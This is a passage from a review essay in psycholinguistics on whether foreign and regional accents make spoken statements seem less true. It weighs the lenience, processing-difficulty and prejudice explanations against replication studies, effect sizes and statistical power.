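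The comparison also had an unusual baseline. The Italian speaker in the trivia studies had a strong regional accent, and her biography mentioned that classmates mocked it, so the results do not show how a foreigner would fare against a speaker of standard Italian. Each participant judged both women, so the contrast was easy to notice, and young people who noticed it may have wanted to appear fair to the immigrant. Lorenzoni and colleagues describe a contrary result from a 2019 experiment by Foucart and colleagues, in which participants watched videos of speakers with native and foreign accents and then read statements from those speakers. Truth ratings did not differ reliably between the speakers.

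### Lenience or different knowledge

Lenience explains the giraffe sentence well. A speaker who says "some" where "all" would be better may be struggling with the language, and a considerate listener overlooks the wording. A trivia sentence about the capital of Botswana has no clumsy wording to overlook, so Lorenzoni and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the trivia, called knowledge lenience.

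They suggest that people expect someone from their own country to know roughly what they know. An Italian who doesn't know the capital of Botswana will assume that Claudia probably doesn't either, so her saying "Gaborone" is poor evidence. A Lithuanian went to different schools and may have learned different facts, so she might know. On this account, people are making a reasonable guess about who is likely to have information they lack, rather than being kind to the foreigner.

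The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people credit foreigners with different knowledge, the advantage should be largest for subjects close to the foreigner's home, such as Baltic rivers, and disappear or reverse for Italian football. It should also disappear when the speaker reads out someone else's statement, as in the messenger procedure of 2010. If people forgive weak language skills, the advantage should grow as the speaker's command of the language gets worse, and appear only where the wording is odd. Lorenzoni and colleagues proposed the knowledge explanation to account for a result they already had, and their studies did not vary the subject of the trivia or how well the foreigner spoke Italian.

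Children offer another way to compare these explanations, because they are native speakers whose language is still developing and who generally know less than adults. *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility of spoken sentences* (Truong and Weber, 2024) used recorded trivia statements in German, most of them translated from the 2010 experiment, and the same 14 cm scale. In the first experiment, 49 native German listeners heard statements from four children aged 6 to 11 and from four adults whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. In the second, 27 listeners heard the same recordings of the children and new recordings of native German adults. The analysis covered only statements the listeners did not already know.

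The children and the foreign adults both averaged 5.9 in the first experiment. In the second, the children averaged 6.7 and the native adults 6.3, an estimated difference of 0.37 cm that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Truong and Weber argue that only lenience accounts for both results. If fondness for children had raised their ratings, the children should have scored higher than the foreign adults too. And native adults can hardly have been harder to follow than children, so difficulty does not explain why listeners believed them less.

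Truong and Weber did not compare foreign adults with native adults directly. Listeners rated the foreigners about the same as children, and children higher than native adults, so Truong and Weber infer that listeners were lenient towards the foreigners. That inference only works if ratings from the two experiments are comparable, and they weren't. Listeners rated the same recordings of the same children 5.9 cm in the first experiment and 6.7 cm in the second, a difference about twice the gap between children and native adults. The first experiment took place online and the second in a laboratory, with different listeners and different adult voices for comparison. Any of these differences could have changed the ratings. The children's and foreigners' ratings could also have matched by coincidence, if listeners held the foreigners' accents against them and were indifferent to the children's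 age.

The gap between children and native adults nevertheless counts against the knowledge explanation, at least for children, since few people expect an eight-year-old to know more than a forty-year-old. Most of the statements were about animals, though, and adults might suspect that a child has just learned about ostriches at school. Lenience in the original sense does not fit much better. The children repeated each sentence after their mothers to keep it fluent, so listeners had few mistakes to forgive, and forgiving a child's mistakes in German is no reason to believe the child's claim that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Truong and Weber attribute the Italian trivia results to the same kind of lenience, although Lorenzoni and colleagues explained them differently. "Lenience" therefore refers to at least two processes in this literature, and there is no direct evidence for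 either in the case of trivia.

### Difficulty and prejudice in hiring

The largest comparison of difficulty with prejudice comes from research on hiring. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (2024), by Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, combined 139 effect sizes covering 4,576 participants. Participants rated candidates with a standard accent as more hireable than those with a non-standard one, by 0.47 of the spread in the ratings, the same measure used for repetition. If difficulty understanding the accent causes this bias, the bias should be larger in studies where the accented candidates were harder to understand. However, the difference in comprehensibility between candidates did not reliably predict the size of the bias.

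The bias was larger when listeners saw the accented candidates as having lower social status, larger for foreign accents than for regional ones, and especially large for women. Prejudice might explain the extra penalty for women, but it is hard to see how difficulty would. The bias was stronger for jobs that involve a lot of communication, which is the result that best supports the difficulty account. But that result could also reflect employers' worries about customers, or prejudiced people using the need for communication as a respectable reason to reject someone.

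The lack of a link with comprehensibility does not show that difficulty is harmless. The test compares whole studies, which also differ in their jobs, accents and participants, and those differences could easily hide a real effect. In experiments that changed only how hard the speaker was to understand, such as Dragojevic and Giles's with added noise, greater difficulty lowered opinions of the speaker. Spence and colleagues therefore have good evidence that difficulty does not fully explain accent bias, but rather weak evidence that it plays no part.

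Listeners tend to rate speakers they find harder to understand as less employable. In *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* (2026), Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich reanalysed data from 192 Calgary residents, each of whom had heard four of eight male job candidates explain what made them good for the job. Half of the eight were native speakers of English and half were native speakers of Spanish. Listeners rated how easy each man was to understand and how likely they would be to hire him, both on 100-point scales. They rated the Spanish speakers about 7 points less employable than the English speakers. Across all the speakers, a man whom a listener found 10 points harder to understand scored about 4 points lower on employability. After the researchers controlled for ease of understanding, accent strength made no reliable difference to employability.

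Teló and colleagues then asked whether listeners' beliefs about accents changed this relationship. After rating the candidates, listeners completed a questionnaire about whether an accent reveals what a person is like and whether speakers could get rid of theirs. Psychologists call such views essentialist beliefs because they treat group membership as reflecting a person's underlying nature. Difficulty understanding a candidate lowered employability ratings more among listeners who held these beliefs more strongly. On average, each extra point of difficulty lowered the rating by about 0.39 points, and this drop grew by 0.05 with each extra point on the seven-point belief scale. When the speech was easy to understand, beliefs made almost no difference.

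The beliefs did not predict how hard listeners found the speakers to understand. Two listeners could find a man equally difficult to understand, but one might blame an unfamiliar accent while the other might decide that he couldn't be bothered to speak properly. This fits the misattribution account, in which listeners must interpret a feeling of effort before it can count against a speaker.

The effect is small, however. The interaction between difficulty and beliefs (about accents and, separately, about gay-sounding voices) explained only about 1% more of the variation in the employability ratings. Teló and colleagues ran the analysis after the main study and call the evidence exploratory. They also measured beliefs after the listeners rated the candidates, so someone who had just given a Spanish speaker a low score might have endorsed harsher views about accents to justify the score.

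### Whether attitudes make speech feel harder

Attitudes might also work earlier, by making the speech itself feel harder to understand. *Comprehension under threat* (Shum, Tse and Wright, 2026) examined this among 691 undergraduates in Hong Kong whose first language was Cantonese. The data come from 2018 to 2020, a time of conflict over Hong Kong's relationship with mainland China, where the official language is Putonghua (Mandarin). Each student heard eight people read the same short passage about a sports event. Some students heard it in Cantonese, read by native speakers and by mainlanders with a Putonghua accent, and others heard it in Putonghua, read by native speakers and by Hong Kong people with a Cantonese accent.

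After rating the speakers, the students answered questions about how much they saw mainland Chinese people as a threat to Hong Kong's resources and way of life. Students who felt more threatened found Putonghua-accented Cantonese harder to understand. Each extra point on the five-point threat scale went with a drop of 0.29 points in comprehensibility (95% interval 0.17 to 0.40). Threat made no reliable difference to how easily students understood native Cantonese speakers, Hong Kong people speaking Putonghua or native Putonghua speakers, so threatened students were not simply marking down every voice from the mainland. Shum and colleagues suggest that people who feel threatened exaggerate an outsider's faults in the one area where their own group is sure to do better, in this case speaking Cantonese.

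This link held up better than the others in the study. Students who felt more threatened also rated the mainlanders' Cantonese as more strongly accented and the speakers as less competent, but both relationships came from the 2018 data alone. As with the Calgary listeners, the researchers measured the attitude after the speech, so hearing a difficult mainland accent could have made some students feel more threatened. Unfamiliarity could also explain the link, because students who rarely talk to mainlanders might both find their Cantonese harder to understand and feel more threatened by them. The researchers allowed for how well students spoke Putonghua but not for how much contact they had with mainlanders.

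Experiments that change who seems to be speaking give stronger evidence that attitudes or expectations come first. Shum and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers played the same recording of Standard American English with a photograph of either an Asian or a white face. Listeners judged the speech more accented and harder to understand when they saw the Asian face. Psychologists call this reverse linguistic stereotyping, because beliefs about the group shape how people hear the accent. In another experiment, listeners first read either positive or negative comments about non-native speakers. Older participants then rated the speech in line with the comments, while younger ones rated it favourably either way, so a brief attempt to change attitudes does not always change what people hear.

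In another study they describe, university instructors with more negative attitudes towards international students' language skills rated non-native speech as less comprehensible than their colleagues did, but transcribed it about as accurately. Difficulty ratings can thus reflect a good deal of attitude, which weakens the link that Lev-Ari and Keysar found between these ratings and disbelief. The transcription test in the 2021 Polish experiment is less affected by this problem, whatever its other faults.

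### What could separate the causes

These findings suggest that listeners' beliefs about a speaker and their difficulty following the speech can affect each other. Noise on a recording makes listeners think less of the speaker, and a photograph that changes their beliefs about the speaker can make identical speech seem harder to follow. The two effects could reinforce each other in a conversation, as a wary listener finds the accent tiring and blames the speaker for it. But most of these studies measured opinions of speakers, and none traced the whole path from an attitude through felt difficulty to a truth rating.

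To test this view, researchers would have to vary the difficulty of the speech and the speaker's supposed identity separately within one experiment. They could record trivia statements in a voice that most listeners cannot place, and add background noise for half the participants. Within each half, they could tell some participants that the speaker grew up abroad and others that she grew up in a distant part of their own country. All participants would rate how true the statements were and how easy the speech was to understand. A transcription test would measure how much they had understood, and response times would give some indication of effort without relying on self-report.

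If difficulty alone lowers credibility, noise should reduce truth ratings by about the same amount whatever participants have been told about the speaker. If participants respond only to identity, the description should affect ratings and the noise should not. If describing the speaker as foreign made the clean recording feel harder to understand without worsening transcription, that would suggest that attitudes shape felt difficulty. And if, as Teló and colleagues suggest, beliefs affect how strongly difficulty influences credibility, noise should lower ratings more for the speaker described as foreign, especially among participants who think that accents reveal character. Researchers would need to measure those beliefs some days beforehand, so that the ratings could not influence them.

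Shum and colleagues recommend experiments that manipulate threat, comprehensibility or both, and tests with accents from other groups. In Hong Kong, that would mean playing Cantonese spoken by Americans or South Asians as well as by mainlanders. If threat from mainlanders lowered the comprehensibility of every group's accent, it would probably be making listeners less tolerant of outsiders in general. If it affected only the mainlanders' accent, the effect would come from their particular identity.

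The effect is also small and therefore hard to study. The only positive effect of a foreign identity on truth ratings here that does not depend on speech was 1.5 points out of 100, and detecting it took 115 people, each rating 80 unknown statements. An experiment testing whether noise changes that effect would need considerably more participants, because a difference between two small differences is harder to measure than either one alone.

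## The view that accent has no general effect on belief, and the replications behind it

Several research teams have repeated or adapted Lev-Ari and Keysar's 2010 experiment and found that a foreign accent made no difference to how true a statement seemed. Their results support the view that accent has no general effect on belief, and that the original effect was either a chance result or specific to certain listeners, voices and instructions. Someone who holds this view can still accept that people mark down job candidates and witnesses with foreign accents. The dispute is about whether people also find these speakers' statements less true.

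The sceptical case consists mostly of null results, meaning studies that found no reliable difference. These are hard to interpret. There may have been no effect to find, but a study can also miss a real effect if it has too few participants or uses accents that its listeners understand easily.

### Noise, accents and prices in Texas

Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, originally wanted to extend the 2010 finding. They reasoned that if effort lowers belief, background noise should lower it too. They tested this on students at the University of Texas at Austin, all native speakers of English. One woman with a native accent recorded the trivia statements. Twenty-six students heard them through white noise (a steady hiss) at one of three volumes and rated each from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). The average rating was 4.80 and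 did not differ reliably between volumes (p = 0.45). A separate group of 24 people had generally rated the noisier recordings as harder to understand.

Souza and Markman then replaced the hiss with babble, the sound of other people talking. Twelve students rated the statements about equally true at all three volumes of babble, but a separate group had found the statements about equally hard to understand at each volume. So the researchers made the babble louder, in some recordings as loud as the speaker, and tested 13 new students. Truth ratings still didn't change, even between volumes that clearly differed in how hard the statements were to understand.

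These experiments are weaker evidence against the difficulty account than they seem, because every statement that students rated had some noise in it. The researchers worried that clean recordings would make students suspicious of the noisy ones. The 2010 ratings and Reber and Schwarz's coloured letters suggest that effortless speech is believed slightly more, and that once listening takes some effort, more effort doesn't lower belief further. If so, students who never heard effortless speech would rate everything near the midpoint of 5, as these students did. Bernard and colleagues' French children did respond to a difference between faint and loud noise, but they had to choose between two contradictory sentences.

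Noise is also easy to notice, so the students may have blamed the recording for the effort of listening. Souza and Markman suggested that the hiss made students concentrate on the meaning, which kept them from feeling that the speech was difficult. If either explanation is right, noise is a poor substitute for an accent.

Their next experiment used real accents. Sixty-five students each heard 16 statements from a native speaker of English, 16 from native speakers of Brazilian Portuguese and 16 from native speakers of Korean, and rated them from 1 to 10. The ratings for the three accents did not differ reliably (p = 0.83). Lev-Ari and Keysar's first experiment had 28 listeners, who each heard about as many statements per accent.

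However, one woman recorded all the native statements in the comparison. If she happened to sound bored or unsure, that could have cancelled whatever advantage native speakers normally have. Testing more students would not have helped, because they would all have heard the same voice. A separate group of 28 people confirmed that the Brazilian and Korean women sounded foreign, but nobody rated how hard they were to understand. Souza and Markman acknowledge that speech can be accented without being hard to understand, and in that case the difficulty account predicts no gap.

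The researchers did measure difficulty in their last experiment, which replaced trivia with shopping. Sixty students read the specifications of products such as a camera, heard a customer review of each and estimated its price. A separate group of 24 people rated the reviews' difficulty from 1 (easy) to 7 (difficult), giving the native speakers' reviews an average of 1.05 and the foreign-accented ones 3.54. With each price range converted to a scale from 0 to 1, estimates averaged 0.44 after positive reviews and 0.17 after negative ones, so the students were clearly listening. If they trusted accented reviewers less, praise from those reviewers should have raised the estimates less and complaints should have lowered them less, but accent made no reliable difference to the estimates or to the effect of the reviews.

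The accented reviews were harder to understand, but a price estimate is only loosely related to a truth rating, because it also depends on the written specifications and on what the student thinks cameras cost. Each student judged only three products in each kind of voice, so chance could have affected the results considerably.

In 2013, Souza and Markman suggested that the 2010 result might be a false positive, since the usual 5% threshold sometimes lets through an effect that isn't there. That was reasonable for a small gap among 28 listeners, but it is much less convincing for the 2021 experiment, because chance hardly ever produces a gap of 22 points among 220 people. Something in that experiment lowered belief in the Polish-accented statements, though it may not have been difficulty in processing the accent.

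### Stereotypes without disbelief

The largest study to find no effect is an online survey reported by Stocker (2017), in which 194 French-speaking and 183 German-speaking Swiss people rated 48 trivia statements recorded in French, Swiss-German, Italian and English accents. According to Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete's *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (2024), a foreign accent had no visible influence on the ratings.

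Stocker also asked participants to match adjectives such as "honest", "educated" and "dubious" to language groups. Their answers showed that they considered some groups more credible than others, but their judgments of statements in those groups' accents did not reflect this. The accents were a little harder to follow. Raters who checked the recordings found every native speaker's statement fully intelligible. In the German version, the same was true of only about half the English speakers' statements and between 62.5% and 82.5% of the French speakers'. In the French version, the figures for accented speakers were 80% to 95%. In most of the remaining statements, only a few words were unclear, so this is weak evidence of difficulty, but it is more than Souza and Markman had in their accent experiment.

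Lorenzoni, who had earlier compared written statements attributed to Italian and foreign students, returned to speech in the 2024 study. She and her colleagues suspected that playing native and foreign voices to the same person leads them to compare "us" and "them". They therefore randomly assigned 60 native Italian speakers to hear either 20 native voices or 20 foreign ones. The foreign speakers all had strong accents and came from 16 countries, a variety meant to keep listeners from getting used to any one accent.

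Participants first heard 40 little-known statements, such as one about the cause of leprosy, and said whether they found each interesting. After five minutes of arithmetic, they heard the same 40 statements mixed with 40 new ones and rated each from 1 (completely false) to 6 (completely true). New statements averaged 3.58 in native voices and 3.50 in foreign-accented ones, while repeated statements averaged 4.17 and 4.15. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.59 points for native speakers and 0.65 for foreign-accented ones, but the difference between these increases was not reliable.

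Lorenzoni and colleagues had expected repetition to help accented statements less, because a statement that is hard to understand connects more weakly with what people already know. The opposite prediction is just as plausible, since a second hearing could help more when a sentence was hard to follow the first time. The ratings of new statements are a cleaner test of accent's effect on belief, because they repeat the comparison that Lev-Ari and Keysar made. Those ratings differed by 0.08 points, or 1.6% of the scale, about a third of the gap Lev-Ari and Keysar found in 2010.

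The researchers also had 109 other people judge the speakers' voices, with about ten people rating each trait. They gave the foreign speakers lower scores on eight of eleven traits, including competence (4.69 against 5.20 on a seven-point scale) and honesty (4.14 against 4.72). Adding these scores to the statistical model did not help explain the truth ratings. Together with Stocker's results, this suggests that listeners can think less of a speaker without finding the speaker's statements less true, at least when the statements are trivia. It is therefore risky to infer disbelief from the many experiments that measured only opinions of the speaker.

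However, each listener in this study heard only native or only foreign voices, which could have hidden a penalty. Someone who hears only foreign voices may centre their ratings on the middle of the scale, while someone who hears both, as people do in ordinary life, can rate the accented statements lower than the native ones. Stocker's listeners and the Texas students heard both kinds of voice, though, and showed no penalty either.

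### Repeating the Polish experiment

The most direct challenge to the positive results is Barlow and colleagues' replication of the 2021 experiment. They preregistered it, publicly filing their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not adjust them later to suit the results. They used the original recordings, and Lev-Ari supplied further materials. In November 2022 they recruited 222 people living in England through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analysed data from 216.

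The 2021 averages ranged from 38 for Polish-accented statements to 60 for British ones. In the replication, the averages for all four combinations of accent and earlier exposure were between 53.20 and 54.83 out of 100. Barlow and colleagues found no effect of accent, no effect of practice with Polish speakers and no interaction between them. The result did not change when they rescaled each participant's ratings to allow for people who used only part of the slider, or when they removed 27 people who had taken more than 40 minutes, had some experience of Polish, or had a social circle that wasn't mainly British.

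The replication also casts doubt on the idea that the 2021 gap was so large because the cover story about police witnesses made listeners suspicious. Barlow and colleagues used wording adapted from the same introduction, and their listeners showed no suspicion. The story could still have had more effect on the original participants, many of whom worked in the public sector, but it cannot have been enough by itself. As other possible explanations, Barlow and colleagues mention that Lev-Ari and her co-author had recruited through contacts, mailing lists and social media, and that public feeling about migration may have changed with Brexit and the pandemic. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

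At the end of the session, participants rated six statements about Polish migrants from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including that Polish migrants take jobs away from English people and that English people are more educated. Participants with higher bias scores gave lower truth ratings, but by about the same amount for both accents. If prejudice lowered belief, they should have rated the Polish-accented statements lower than the British-accented ones, so they may just have been more sceptical.

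This makes it unlikely that prejudiced listeners marked the Poles down while friendlier ones marked them up, leaving an average gap of zero. But the questionnaire is a crude measure. It counts as bias both the belief that Poles take English people's jobs and the belief that they have a stronger work ethic, though the second is hardly a reason to doubt someone. It also captures only the views that participants were willing to report.

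### The studies side by side

The table below compares these results with those of the earlier experiments. It also includes four studies that differ in their listeners or in what counted as an unfamiliar accent: Podlipský and colleagues on speech in noise, Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl on non-native listeners, Frances and colleagues on regional accents, and Wetzel and Gygax on familiar and unfamiliar accents of French.

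| Study | Listeners and language | Design | Effect of the accent on truth ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, 2010, first experiment | 28 native speakers of American English | Each heard native, mildly accented and heavily accented voices | Lower by 4.6% (mild) and 5.4% (heavy) of the scale |
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, 2010, second experiment | 27 native speakers of English | Same recordings, after a warning about difficulty | None for mild accents; lower by 4% for heavy ones |
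| Souza and Markman, 2013 | 65 US students, English | Each heard one native voice and Brazilian and Korean voices | None |
| Podlipský and colleagues, 2016 | Native listeners | Native and non-native voices in noise | None, though ratings were weakly related to response times |
| Stocker, 2017 | 194 French-speaking and 183 German-speaking Swiss | Online survey with four accents | None |
| Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl, 2017 | Non-native listeners, English | Native and non-native voices, seven-point scale | Tentative evidence of lower ratings |
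| Frances and colleagues, 2018 | Native speakers of Spanish in Spain | Regional accents, with some statements repeated | No penalty; stronger regional accents sometimes rated higher |
| Wetzel and Gygax, 2021 | Native speakers of French | Familiar and unfamiliar accents, native and foreign | No penalty for foreign accents |
| Grabka and Lev-Ari, 2021 | 220 native speakers of British English | Polish and British voices, after practice with one or the other | Lower by 22 points in 100, or by 14 after practice with Polish voices |
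| Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2022, third study | 115 Italians | Written statements attributed to an Italian or a Lithuanian | Higher by 1.5 points in 100 for the Lithuanian |
| Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2024 | 60 native speakers of Italian | Separate groups heard native or foreign voices | None |
| Barlow and colleagues, 2024 | 216 native speakers of English in England | Replication of the 2021 experiment | None |
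| Truong and Weber, 2024 | 49 and 27 native speakers of German | Children compared with foreign adults, then with native adults | Not tested directly; foreigners rated the same as children |

Lev-Ari and her collaborators ran both of the studies that found a clear penalty among native listeners, and no other team in the table found a comparable one. This is a reason for caution, because researchers in one laboratory tend to make similar choices about voices, statements and instructions, and an effect may depend on those choices in ways nobody has noticed. It is not a reason for suspicion, since Lev-Ari shared her recordings and instructions with the people who tried to repeat her work.

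However, counting results is a crude way to weigh the evidence. Several of the null studies are small, and each also differs from the 2010 experiment in some other way. For example, Podlipský and colleagues assigned particular statements to particular speakers. As Truong and Weber point out in *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility*, some statements may have sounded more plausible than others, which could have distorted the comparison between voices.

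### Whether the accents were hard to follow

Experimenters often run a manipulation check, which measures whether they changed what they meant to change. To test the difficulty account, they need evidence that the accented speech was harder for the listeners who judged it to process. Without that evidence, a null result may mean only that the accents were too easy to understand.

Barlow and colleagues make this argument about their own study. Participants who had heard only British voices beforehand transcribed an average of 50.47 of the 60 content words in the Polish-accented sentences, and those who had heard Polish voices transcribed 50.10. In 2021, the corresponding figures were 35.99 and 51.71, so the newer listeners understood the Polish speakers about as well without practice as the original listeners had with it. Polish is the second most common main language in England and Wales,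 and most participants reported some knowledge of another language, which may also have helped. Barlow and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with the difficulty account, which predicts no gap if the accent gave listeners no trouble.

Barlow and colleagues say that accent had no effect on comprehension, which goes a little further than their data. They compared two groups with different practice, not two accents. The transcription task contained only Polish-accented sentences, so nobody knows how many words the same people would have caught from British speakers. Participants missed about ten words in sixty. Some of these may have been typing errors, because the scoring program accepted only exact matches, but others may reflect real difficulty.

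Transcription also doesn't measure the kind of effort that Munro and Derwing's timing experiment detected. Barlow's listeners could have caught most of the Polish speakers' words and still found them more tiring to listen to, in which case the difficulty account predicts that they would believe those speakers slightly less. Response times for the truth ratings might have shown whether they did find them more tiring. The study is strong evidence against a large penalty for Polish accents in Britain, but only weak evidence against the idea that effort lowers belief.

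The Italian study had a check that compared the accents, and the answer depended on who gave it. Participants rated each speaker from 1 (very difficult to understand) to 6 (extremely clear) after the main task. The native speakers averaged 5.30 and the foreigners 5.07, and the difference was not reliable. The outside evaluators, however, found the foreigners clearly harder to understand, with averages of 5.68 for them and 6.34 for the native speakers. (The second figure is higher than the top of the six-point scale that Lorenzoni and colleagues describe, so there is a mistake in either the number or the scale.)

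The two groups had good reasons to disagree. The evaluators heard all 40 speakers read the same sentence and could compare them, while each participant heard only native or only foreign voices, and had heard every speaker several times before rating clarity. The foreign recordings were about a quarter longer than the native ones, 4.2 seconds on average against 3.3. The accents probably took some extra effort to understand at first, but by the end less than the evaluators' ratings suggest. Lorenzoni and colleagues doubt that listeners simply adapted, since Lev-Ari and Keysar's listeners heard fewer speakers for longer and still believed the accented ones less.

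None of the null studies described here clearly shows that its own listeners found accented trivia harder to process than native trivia. The positive studies do not fully show this either. In the first 2010 experiment, four people other than the listeners rated the difficulty of the voices, and the 2021 transcription task, which Barlow and colleagues copied, had no British sentences.

The difficulty account cannot be tested if its defenders explain every null result by saying that the accents must have been easy to follow. They would need to say in advance how much harder speech must be before belief should fall, for instance, how much longer listeners must take to respond. They would also have to accept that if strong foreign accents in Texas, Italy and Switzerland are usually easy enough to leave belief intact, the sceptics are right that there is no general penalty, even if Lev-Ari is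 right about speech that is hard to follow.

### How small a penalty the null studies could have missed

A null result is most informative when it comes with a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. Barlow and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.41 for accent, with a standard error of 1.28. They used sum coding, which in their statistics program, R, normally gives one accent the value +1 and the other −1. With those values, the gap between the accents is twice the coefficient. The four condition averages fit this reading. Under it, the reported coefficients imply a gap of 1.56 points between the highest and lowest averages, close to the actual 1.63. Values of +½ and −½ would imply a gap of only 0.78.

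The estimated gap is therefore about 0.8 points out of 100, with a 95% interval extending 5.0 points on either side. Barlow and colleagues do not state which accent scored higher. If the British accent did, the data are compatible with anything from a 5.8-point penalty for Polish-accented statements to a 4.2-point advantage. If the Polish accent did, the largest compatible penalty is 4.2 points.

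In both cases the interval excludes the 2021 gaps of 22 and 14 points by a wide margin. It does not clearly exclude the 2010 gaps, equal to 4.6 and 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, which would fall inside the interval if the British statements scored higher and just outside it if the Polish ones did. The replication is strong evidence that the large 2021 penalty does not hold for British listeners in general, but it does not show whether a small one exists.

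The same figures give the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The study was practically certain to detect a penalty of 14 points or more, but had only about a one in two chance of detecting a penalty of 5 points.

Recruiting more people might not have narrowed the interval much. The same participants and ratings produced an estimate of whether practice changed the accent gap with a standard error of 0.29, and the standard error for the accent gap itself is more than four times as large. The extra uncertainty probably comes from the recordings, perhaps because the statistical model treated the British and Polish versions of a statement as unrelated items. If so, a reanalysis that paired the two versions might narrow the interval considerably. Barlow and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could try this without a new experiment.

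The Italian study also had only about an even chance of detecting a penalty like the one in 2010. Its 60 participants were split into two groups, so only about 30 people heard each accent. Some people give higher ratings than others whatever they hear, which cancels out when the same person rates both accents but adds noise when separate groups rate them. For new statements, Lorenzoni and colleagues estimated the effect of accent at 0.15 in log-odds, a measure of how far the accent shifts the odds of a higher rating. The standard error was 0.17, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.48. Given how widely the ratings varied, a penalty of 5% of the scale would be roughly 0.35 in log-odds, only about twice the standard error.

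Two studies that each have a 50% chance of missing a real effect will both miss it about a quarter of the time, so these two null results are only moderate evidence against a small penalty. Stocker's survey is probably better evidence, because its 377 participants each rated several accents. Even so, the number of speakers limits how much adding listeners would help.

A meta-analysis of all these studies could give a more precise answer, but nobody appears to have published one on accents and truth ratings. FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists Barlow and colleagues' study as the only replication of the 2021 experiment and records it as failed. That label is accurate for the accent gap, but Barlow and colleagues say their results shouldn't count as a failure to replicate the role of difficulty. A meta-analysis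 would have to account for unpublished work. If small accent experiments that found no effect went unpublished, as seems to have happened in the research on repetition, the published record would exaggerate the penalty.

Kuyucu (2025) found an effect in the other direction in a master's thesis, *Telaffuzda Kaybolmak* (Turkish for "Lost in Pronunciation"). Participants rated how warm, competent and truthful speakers seemed. They rated speakers with non-standard accents as less competent but more truthful than speakers with standard ones, and the extra warmth they heard in the non-standard accents accounted for the difference in truthfulness. These ratings measure speaker credibility, so they do not show that listeners would also find trivia more true when a non-standard speaker says it. But they are a further reason to doubt that a non-standard accent generally makes listeners trust a speaker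 less.

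## Unfamiliar dialects, non-native listeners and second-language readers

Most people who rated statements in these experiments were native speakers of the language they heard, and most of the accents were foreign. This makes it hard to tell why an accent matters, because foreign speech is often unfamiliar, tiring to follow and linked to a low-status group all at once. Other pairings of listener and accent can separate these factors. A Londoner may follow a Birmingham accent without effort and still think it sounds uneducated, while a Czech student may find another Czech's English easier to follow than an American's.

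If credibility depends on how much effort it takes to understand a speaker, listeners should believe a clear speaker from a region they look down on more than a hard-to-understand speaker from a country they admire. The opposite should hold if credibility depends on the standing of the speaker's group.

### Native accents from far away

A regional accent, such as a Liverpool accent heard in Texas, marks a speaker as an outsider without suggesting a poor command of the language. Frances, Costa and Baus (2018), in *On the effects of regional accents on memory and credibility*, tested whether being an outsider is enough to make a speaker less believable. They played Latin American accents to native Spanish speakers in Barcelona, choosing the accents as the most distinct and culturally distant from the local one. They avoided accents with strong low-prestige associations so that snobbery would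 not affect the result.

Ten of the speakers lived in or around Barcelona, and ten came from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Cuba and Peru. The researchers made false statements by swapping the endings of true ones, for example changing "tomatoes" to "potatoes" in "The French gave the name the apple of love to tomatoes". Twenty-five people heard 60 statements and rated each from 1 (false) to 9 (true). True statements averaged 5.14 in local voices and 5.09 in Latin American ones, and false statements averaged 4.80 and 4.78.

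The listeners clearly noticed the accents, rating the Latin Americans 7.07 and the local speakers 1.90 on a nine-point scale of how foreign to Spain a voice sounded. They found the two groups almost equally easy to understand, however, rating them 7.86 and 8.01 out of 9. The experiment therefore comes close to isolating the effect of knowing that a speaker is from elsewhere, and that knowledge did not noticeably lower belief.

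The study by Frances and colleagues had only 25 listeners and could have missed a small penalty. Its statistical model put the effect of accent at −0.01 points with a standard error of 0.18, so a penalty of about 0.36 points, or 4.5% of the scale, would still fit the data. That is roughly the size of the penalty Lev-Ari and Keysar found for mild foreign accents. Frances and colleagues also calculated that their ratings were 4.6 times as likely if accent had no effect as if it had one, which is usually considered moderate evidence for no effect. Still, most ratings were close to 5, in effect "I don't know", and listeners who are mostly unsure have few chances to show a bias.

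The researchers tried to get round this with repetition. Another 25 people heard 60 statements and then rated 60 written ones. Half repeated the spoken statements word for word, and half had different endings. Repeated statements averaged 5.9 and changed ones 4.1. That gap is far larger than in most repetition experiments, probably because people had a reason to reject statements that contradicted what they had just heard.

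Repetition added 2.03 points when the first hearing was in a local voice and 1.62 when it was in a Latin American one. The estimated difference between these gains in the model was only about 0.1, with a standard error of 0.29, so it may be due to chance. Listeners in this experiment found the Latin American voices slightly harder to understand (7.84 against 8.21), but this had no clear effect on what they later believed.

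The Barcelona listeners also recognised statements from both kinds of voice equally well when their memory was tested. In 2012 Lev-Ari and Keysar had reported that people remember foreign-accented speech in less detail when they are listening only to understand it. They suggested that listeners expect a non-native speaker to make mistakes and so attend less closely to the exact words. The Barcelona result fits the idea that a foreign accent changes how people listen partly because it marks the speaker as a learner, which a Chilean accent does not.

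In the rating experiment, people even gave slightly higher truth ratings to statements in stronger accents. This result deserves little weight because it did not reappear in the repetition experiment and was one of several such correlations that Frances and colleagues tested.

Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax (2021), in *Do non-native and unfamiliar accents sound less credible?*, separated unfamiliarity from foreignness more directly by comparing French speakers whose accents were native or foreign, and familiar or unfamiliar. Native listeners did not rate statements in foreign accents as less true than statements in native ones. According to Kuyucu's thesis, the study also found that familiarity with an accent did not make statements seem truer. The difficulty account predicts that it should, provided the unfamiliar accents took more effort to understand. The study appeared in the *Journal of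 Articles in Support of the Null Hypothesis*, which publishes studies that found no effect.

### Low prestige without unfamiliarity

Listeners can admire an unfamiliar accent. Frances and colleagues cite research in which Americans judged British accents more prestigious than their own, and French-speaking Belgians thought speakers from France more competent than fellow Belgians. Listeners can also look down on an accent they know well, as British research on witnesses shows.

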